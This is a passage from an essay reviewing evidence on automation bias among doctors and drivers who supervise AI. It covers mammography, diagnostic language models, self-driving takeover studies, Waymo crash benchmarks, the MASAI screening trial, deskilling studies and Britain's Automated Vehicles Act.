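In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. This rating was right for all of the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

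| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct when the advice was right | Expected errors if 30% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 79.7% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 81.3% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 82.3% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula to the other two, using the experiment's error rate of 12 in 40. The advice alone would have been wrong 30% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists improved on it, and only slightly. Even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong ratings, either accepting them or replacing them with another mistake. It would be hard to blame a junior radiologist severely for missing an error that four out of five of her peers would also have failed to correct.

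The experiment does not show that the advice caused all of these mistakes. Every scan came with a suggestion, so some radiologists might have misread the same scans without one. A rating one step too high or low also may not change what happens to the patient.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made the missing comparison between readings with and without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways, and the AI marked some harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience protected readers completely here but only partly with the mammograms, though three very experienced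 readers are too few to settle the matter.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether AI could help reviewers by showing its reasons. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients could not breathe properly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that participants were right about 73% of the time unaided. Reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

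The researchers had also trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The highlighting showed that the models were relying on irrelevant features such as bone density, yet clinicians who saw it did no better than those who didn't. To use such an explanation, a doctor has to understand the image, notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, and trust her own judgment over the software's prediction.

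### Doctors who consult language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray but may also be more persuasive. In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

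Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received correct ones, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The gap was 14 points after adjustment for other differences. The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger, because the first group's average includes three cases with correct advice. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without the flawed advice.

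The form of a machine's advice affects how often doctors repeat its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, others saw step-by-step reasoning, and others saw a ranked list of five possibilities. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 31% of the time with the plain answer, 30% with the reasoning and 80% with the list.

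Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning had the highest overall accuracy, but they repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only its answer. The figures better support a warning that a list of possible diagnoses may make it seem that the right one must be on the list. This comparison is also imperfect, because the model made mistakes on different cases in each format.

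In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered each question before seeing the AI's answer and its cited sources, and could then change their answers. Recording their first answers made it possible to tell whether a doctor had adopted the AI's error or had reached the same wrong answer independently. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

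In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). They gave it up in only two of the 25 decisions where none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in 15 of the 23 where at least one did. Citations are supposed to help reviewers catch mistakes, but here they often accompanied the mistakes that doctors accepted. The doctors judged the sources themselves, however, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways.

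The doctors were also too reluctant to accept good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 64% of the time. On 192 of the questions, the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, somewhat more often than the doctors who used it.

### What the machine leaves out

A reviewer checking the software's recommendations will not see a test that it failed to recommend. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists assess thousands of possible actions in 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Following a model's recommendations without further judgement could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

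Wu and colleagues then asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans. Doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had made, and scored below many AI systems working alone. Because the doctors and the AI made different mistakes, adding all the AI's suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the AI achieved.

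That calculation does not describe a practical way to supervise AI, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion no longer filters out bad ones. It does suggest that doctors could write their own plan first and the software could then list the differences between that plan and its own. The doctor would have to accept or reject each difference, which is easier than noticing that something is missing.

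### Taking over from a car

A radiologist may have minutes to check a scan, but a driver may have only a few seconds to correct a car. In a typical simulator experiment, the car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else. An alert then signals the participant to take over, and researchers measure how long the participant takes to do so.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people at 70 mph in situations that were not urgent. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and generally longer if they had been doing another task. At that speed a car covers about 60 m in 2 seconds and 800 m in 26. The slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so the figures are weak evidence about emergencies. Still, if a car maker allows ten seconds because the average driver needs five, some drivers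 may not have enough time.

A driver who looks up from her email has to put her hands back on the wheel and also work out which lane she is in, what the cars around her are doing and why she needs to take over. She may start steering before she has worked this out.

These experiments mainly concern Level 3 cars, which alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. The driver of a Level 2 car may get no alert, because the system often does not detect its own mistake. She has to notice that the car should be braking, judge that it won't, and brake herself. Waiting to see whether the car will react uses up the time she needs to stop it.

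*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a test-track experiment with 76 drivers. After about half an hour of reliable automated driving, they came upon a stationary car or a large bag in their lane, and their own car did not react. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object although they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. The drivers who crashed had apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

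This result shows a limit of driver monitoring, which uses a camera or sensors in the steering wheel to check that the driver is paying attention. A camera could have warned George McGee when he bent down for his phone before the Key Largo crash, or Rafaela Vasquez when she kept looking down in Tempe. It would have done little for the 21 people on the test track, who were already doing everything it could check.

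### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Laziness alone doesn't explain why attention drifts. In a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Monitoring a system less closely when it nearly always works is often sensible, but it makes the rare failure easier to miss.

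If a car's driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 3,000 hours and the owner uses it for 300 hours a year, she will encounter such a mistake about once in ten years. In the hours between, the result is the same whether she watches carefully or daydreams, so she comes to believe that watching is unnecessary. A radiologist at least gets practice from the ordinary disagreements that come up every week.

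A more reliable car can therefore make its driver a worse supervisor while making the road safer. If a fleet's cars make 100 dangerous mistakes a year and drivers catch 80% of them, there are 20 crashes. If an update cuts the mistakes to 10 but drivers catch only 40%, there are six crashes. Fewer people get hurt, but the driver is less likely to have been ready in each remaining crash.

### An independent first reading

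If the machine's answer sways people, one remedy is to have them form an opinion before they see it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, whose experiments tested how jurors judge this practice, calls it one possible safeguard but says its effect on accuracy needs more research.

A trial with 70 American doctors found no clear overall advantage to consulting an AI before or after answering. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some doctors used a customised GPT-4 from the start, and others used it only after writing down their own answers. The AI then compared the two sets of answers and commented on where they differed. Doctors averaged 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be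 due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors scored about 9 points higher when they consulted the AI first.

But the trial had no planted errors, so it tested whether the order improves average performance with a good model. A first reading might still protect patients in the few cases where the model is badly wrong. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest this protection is limited. All their doctors had already committed to an answer, but they still abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases where the AI's mistake seemed well sourced.

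Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but they noticed that those answers seemed to influence its analysis anyway. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the doctor's notes from the software as well as the software's answer from the doctor.

### Warnings and selective referral

Another approach directs the reviewer's attention to the cases that most need it. In a 2026 trial, 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral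 Nudges*, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

The warnings were only as reliable as the other models' ability to detect the errors. Mistakes that a researcher inserts on purpose may be easy for those models to detect. But if all four models had learned the same outdated advice about a drug, the light would be green, and the doctor might check less carefully than with no light.

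Selective referral sends the reviewer only the cases where the software is unsure. In the earlier example with 300 errors in 10,000 scans, suppose the software refers 2,000 scans that contain 200 of the errors. A radiologist who catches 45% of those errors corrects 90, but she adds 18 if she wrongly overrules 1% of the 1,800 correct readings. That leaves 228 errors, compared with 262 when she reviewed everything, and she reads only a fifth as many scans. Even if she catches only 20% of the errors she sees, selective referral lowers the total to 278, while reviewing every scan raises it to 337.

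The gain comes from not having her review thousands of correct readings, which she could only make worse. It disappears if the software cannot identify its doubtful answers. A random 2,000 scans would contain about 60 errors, and reviewing them would leave about 292 errors in total. The referred scans are also likely to be difficult. If she wrongly overrules 5% of the correct readings among them instead of 1%, she adds as many errors as she removes. In any case, nobody reviews the 100 errors to which the software assigned high confidence.

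*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites the MASAI breast-screening trial, in which a single reading supported by AI performed as well as the standard two readings and reduced radiologists' work by 44%. Neither MASAI nor the study behind Vara's certification tested leaving scans without a human reader.

### Later review of an AI consultation

Google has tested a version of its medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The chatbot writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor who never meets the patient later reads the note and the transcript, makes edits, and decides whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

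In 60 consultations with actors playing patients, AMIE's leading diagnosis was right 81.7% of the time. The figure was 53.3% for less experienced doctors working under the same restrictions and 63.3% for a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Review took the doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Independent doctors judged that the reviewers' edits to AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in about four of the 60 cases and worsened it in 13. When reviewers edited notes by the human groups, the diagnoses tended to improve. This fits the formula, because AMIE made fewer mistakes, so reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses they could make worse. Some edits had other purposes, such as shortening the note or advising more urgent care, so the reviewers may have helped in ways that the diagnosis scores do not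 measure.

The design also limited what reviewers could find. AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. A careful reviewer could notice a missing question in the transcript and ask for a follow-up, but reviewers approved the message in 93.3% of cases. Independent doctors thought the reviewer's decision was appropriate in only half. The reviewers were new to the system, so practice might improve these results. The study used actors with scripted answers, but the doctors who check Doctronic's renewals in Utah do a similar job with real patients.

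### Laboratory errors and real ones

The machines in most of these experiments were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. After the first ten mammograms, 30% of the suggested ratings were wrong, and in the trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong. Experiments also include a larger share of sick patients than real screening does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one cancer for every healthy case, whereas the large German study of Vara's software found six or seven cancers per 1,000 women. Researchers raise these rates because an experiment with realistic ones would need thousands of scans to produce a handful of errors.

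Experiments with high error rates exaggerate how many patients bad advice would harm. If doctors accept 80% of wrong answers, software that is wrong 30% of the time leaves 24 uncorrected errors per 100 patients, and software that is wrong 2% of the time leaves fewer than two. But the share of errors that doctors accept could be higher in practice than in the laboratory, because a doctor who has seen no mistakes for a month has less reason to look for them than a participant who has already caught two in ten cases.

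A lung pathology trial came closer to realistic conditions. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 of these, pathologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This is far better than the mammogram results, but the pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, because in some of those cases they may have been wrong without the AI too.

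Dependence on AI can be harder to detect outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments. But the notes could look alike on average even if a few doctors had accepted a serious mistake.

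A hospital could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in their ordinary work, as long as it removed them before they affected a patient. It would need to plant many errors to get a useful estimate. If a radiologist caught 20 of 50, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 54%, so the hospital would not know whether it exceeded the 32% needed in the first example. If she caught 160 of 400, the range would narrow to about 35% to 45%. The hospital could then conclude that her review removed more errors than it added, provided that her rate of wrongful overrides was 1%.

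## Results from systems in daily use

The argument for a duty to delegate depends on machines causing less harm than people do on real roads and in real clinics. The evidence that they do is strongest for robotaxis. In medicine, the best trial kept radiologists involved, and much less is known about software that works without them.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside an estimated rate for human drivers on similar streets.

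| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Over the distance Waymo's cars drove, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries, while Waymo's cars had about 183. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had three. With so few crashes, luck could have lowered Waymo's count, but its long-run average over that distance would probably still be below nine.

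These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Crashes between vehicles at intersections show the largest difference in numbers, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The gap is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so these figures cannot show how often a human driver was following too closely and how often the Waymo car braked unexpectedly.

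Earlier papers in scientific journals reached similar results. In 2024, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Their main results were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The advantage has lasted while the total distance grew almost fortyfold. But Waymo's figures combine every version of its software, so if a recent update had made the cars worse, the effect would be slow to appear.

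### How researchers build the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

The human benchmark for injury crashes also includes an estimate of those not reported to the police. NHTSA puts these at 32% of all injury crashes, so 68 recorded crashes count as 100. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction.

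The researchers count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles before a collision has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if researchers compared it with one crash per 200 miles.

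Excluding freeways makes the comparison fairer but limits the driving it covers. Waymo's figures provide little evidence about safety on freeways, where it has driven few miles, or in snow, since none of its five areas gets much. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

Differences in reporting can make robotaxis look worse than they are. Companies have had to report minor scrapes that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records of human crashes would be unfair to the company, but deciding which ones to leave out requires judgement, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

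### Independent checks

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, describes how IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept the 22% that met this test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

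That difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 driverless Waymo crashes. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and a company with poor results has little reason to release the data. The evidence therefore shows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but not that all driverless cars do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies. If driverless cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their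 crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper's results fit the pattern in Waymo's data, but a mix of crash types cannot show how often cars crash.

Insurance claims provide another check that is closer to fault, because they record when other people seek compensation for a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

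All these studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. It is less useful to a sober, attentive driver who wants to know whether a robotaxi would be safer than driving herself, or to someone who would otherwise take the bus.

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash counts omit dangerous driving that hurts no one, such as passing a stopped school bus.

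### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.26, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is e^(−rN). The 95% upper bound on the death rate after *N* such miles is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. This happens when *rN* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*. For the bound to be as low as 1.26 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000126, or about 238 million miles, without a death.

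Waymo passed that distance in the first half of 2026, but the formula applies only if nobody died. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate count, saying it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. The combined category contains about three crashes, any of which may have been fatal. Each death would raise the bound and the distance required.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to lower the bound to 1.26 |
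|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 238 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 377 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 500 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 615 million |

With even one death, Waymo's record could not yet show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though this would not mean that they kill more. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo mostly drives in cities.

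The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, since many of the same things cause both. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or texting, and Waymo designs them to obey speed limits. But the share of serious crashes that kill someone could be different for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Software that nearly always brakes in time, but very occasionally fails to detect a person and hits them at full speed, would have few crashes, and a high share of them would be fatal.

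Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the company's simulator reproduces real road conditions.

### Supervised cars need separate figures

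None of these results apply to Tesla's Autopilot or other Level 2 systems, in which a person is supposed to correct the car's mistakes. Suppose a car makes ten mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and its driver corrects nine. The car will crash once per million miles, but it would crash ten times without the driver. A good safety record for a supervised car therefore does not show that it could safely drive alone. IIHS left 25 Waymo crashes out of its crash rate because a person had been supervising the car.

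Crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crashes that companies report to the federal regulator, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the number of Teslas on the road. A fair comparison would require knowing how many miles each system had driven, on what kinds of road, and how often the driver had to intervene.

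### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Medicine, unlike driving, has a large randomised trial conducted in an ordinary public service. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's national breast-screening programme to standard or software-supported mammogram reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software scored each scan, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and highlighted suspicious areas.

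| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found and only seven more false alarms, with 44% fewer readings. The programme could therefore find more cancers without many more false alarms.

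Some cancers would never cause harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, but about half of the additional ones were high-grade, the more dangerous kind. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* concluded that the increase was probably a benefit.

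Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that the rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI support, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which was within that limit. AI-supported screening also detected 80.5% of all the cancers diagnosed in its group, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

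In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated for harmless tumours. Measuring deaths would take many more years and perhaps a larger trial.

MASAI supports a limited form of delegation. The software alone determined whether a scan needed a second radiologist, a decision with consequences for the patient, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. The results are good evidence for dropping the second reader from low-risk scans, and much weaker evidence for dropping both readers.

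### Software that clears X-rays alone

Software that clears normal chest X-rays removes the human reader. Part of the case for it is that it would reduce delays. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* estimates that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the choice is between an immediate result from software and a radiologist's report a month or more later.

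A British study tested ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, against 82,761 existing reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software cleared 9,821 X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported something abnormal in 426 of these cases, but the difference was clinically significant in only 15, or about one in 650. The clinicians may have been wrong in some of them, and the clinicians and the software may both have missed the same disease in others.

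Two smaller studies show why a high detection rate does not guarantee a reliable all-clear. One, a hospital study reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, also tested ChestLink. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* describes the other, a service evaluation of a similar product, and gives the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared in the hospital study.

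| | Hospital study | Service evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that were abnormal | 1,100 of 1,529 | 64 of 522 |
| Abnormal X-rays flagged | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Normal X-rays cleared | 28% | 76% |
| Total cleared | About 130 | 348 |
| Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | About 10 (8%) | 2 (0.6%) |

ChestLink missed a smaller share of abnormal X-rays, but a larger share of its all-clears were wrong. This was because most of the hospital patients had something abnormal and the software cleared few of the healthy ones. An all-clear from the same software would therefore be more trustworthy in routine health checks than in a hospital ward.

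In the hospital study, the software still did better at catching critical findings, flagging 99.8% of the X-rays that had them, compared with 93.5% for the radiologists' reports. That is about one missed critical case compared with 40. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a study by Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues, which also found that software could clear X-rays with no more critical misses than radiologists.

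The British and hospital studies used X-rays that clinicians had already reported, so no patient depended on the software alone. Some clinics have gone further, including a public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which uses ChestLink in routine health checks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. To find out how many illnesses the software misses, the clinic would have to follow the patients the software clears or have radiologists reread a sample of their X-rays.

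Eye screening has better evidence of accuracy because the IDx-DR trial took place in ordinary clinics, but the trial did not measure whether fewer patients lost their sight.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Delegation could also do harm when the machine is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the day.

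Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after they had got used to it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined on days when it was off. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of these patients. The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it.

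Other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

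The patients differed too. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences probably persisted. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many growths they find.

On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Over-reliance on the software could have lowered detection both with and without it, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

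If the loss of skill is real, it affects how researchers should measure the software's benefit. The software seemed to raise detection by about three percentage points compared with days when it was off, but detection with it on was still three points lower than before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit by comparing the software with doctors who had already come to depend on it.

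A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors did better with the software but showed no clear gain or loss of skill after they stopped using it.

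The Norwegian result is reassuring, but the trial's margin of error does not rule out a fall in the experienced doctors' detection rate to about 23%. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent. A hospital that wants doctors to take over when its software fails should therefore measure how well they work without it.

### Individual victims and the spread of risk

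Waymo's cars still had about 183 injury crashes despite the 82% reduction, and each victim can ask what happened in theirs. One crash may have involved a speeding driver who ran a red light, and another a software fault that engineers had known about for weeks. The company would deserve blame for the second crash even though its cars reduced harm on average.

The average does help Waymo answer a different complaint from a victim, that it should never have put driverless cars on the road. The company can reply that the cars have prevented many more injuries than they have caused. That is a good defence of the decision to run the service, but not of every choice within it, such as how fast the cars pass a hidden pavement.

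MASAI's net gain of 76 cancers also does not show how many cancers AI-supported reading missed that double reading would have found. It may have missed none, or it may have found 100 extra cancers and missed 24. A woman whose cancer appeared between screenings cannot tell from the trial whether a second radiologist would have seen it. Her hospital could ask two radiologists to reread her scan, and should tell her what they find.

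How fairly the risks are spread depends on who still gets hurt. Waymo's figures are encouraging because injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians and 86% lower for cyclists, so protecting passengers has not put people outside the car at greater risk. MASAI's higher detection rate also held across age groups and levels of breast density.

Broad categories can still hide a group that does worse. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93. If six of the seven had involved children, compared with five of the 93, pedestrians as a whole would be much safer but children would be slightly less safe. With only seven crashes, a breakdown by age could easily mislead, so a regulator worried about children would also need to test the cars on a closed track with child-sized dummies.

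## Laws and professional rules on who answers and what oversight remains

Even robotaxis that cause far fewer injuries than human drivers still cause some, and after each injury the police, the regulator and the victim need someone to answer for it. Under traffic law, that is usually the driver. Britain, Germany and California have each had to choose someone else for self-driving cars.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

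The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them, which excludes every Level 2 system. The government has to authorise each type of car, and a company, usually the car maker or the software developer, has to take responsibility for it. The company must ensure that the car drives safely and legally for as long as it is in use.

Some of these cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can take over. While the car drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge her for how it drives. If it runs a red light while she reads her email, the regulator could fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. She must still be fit and licensed to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

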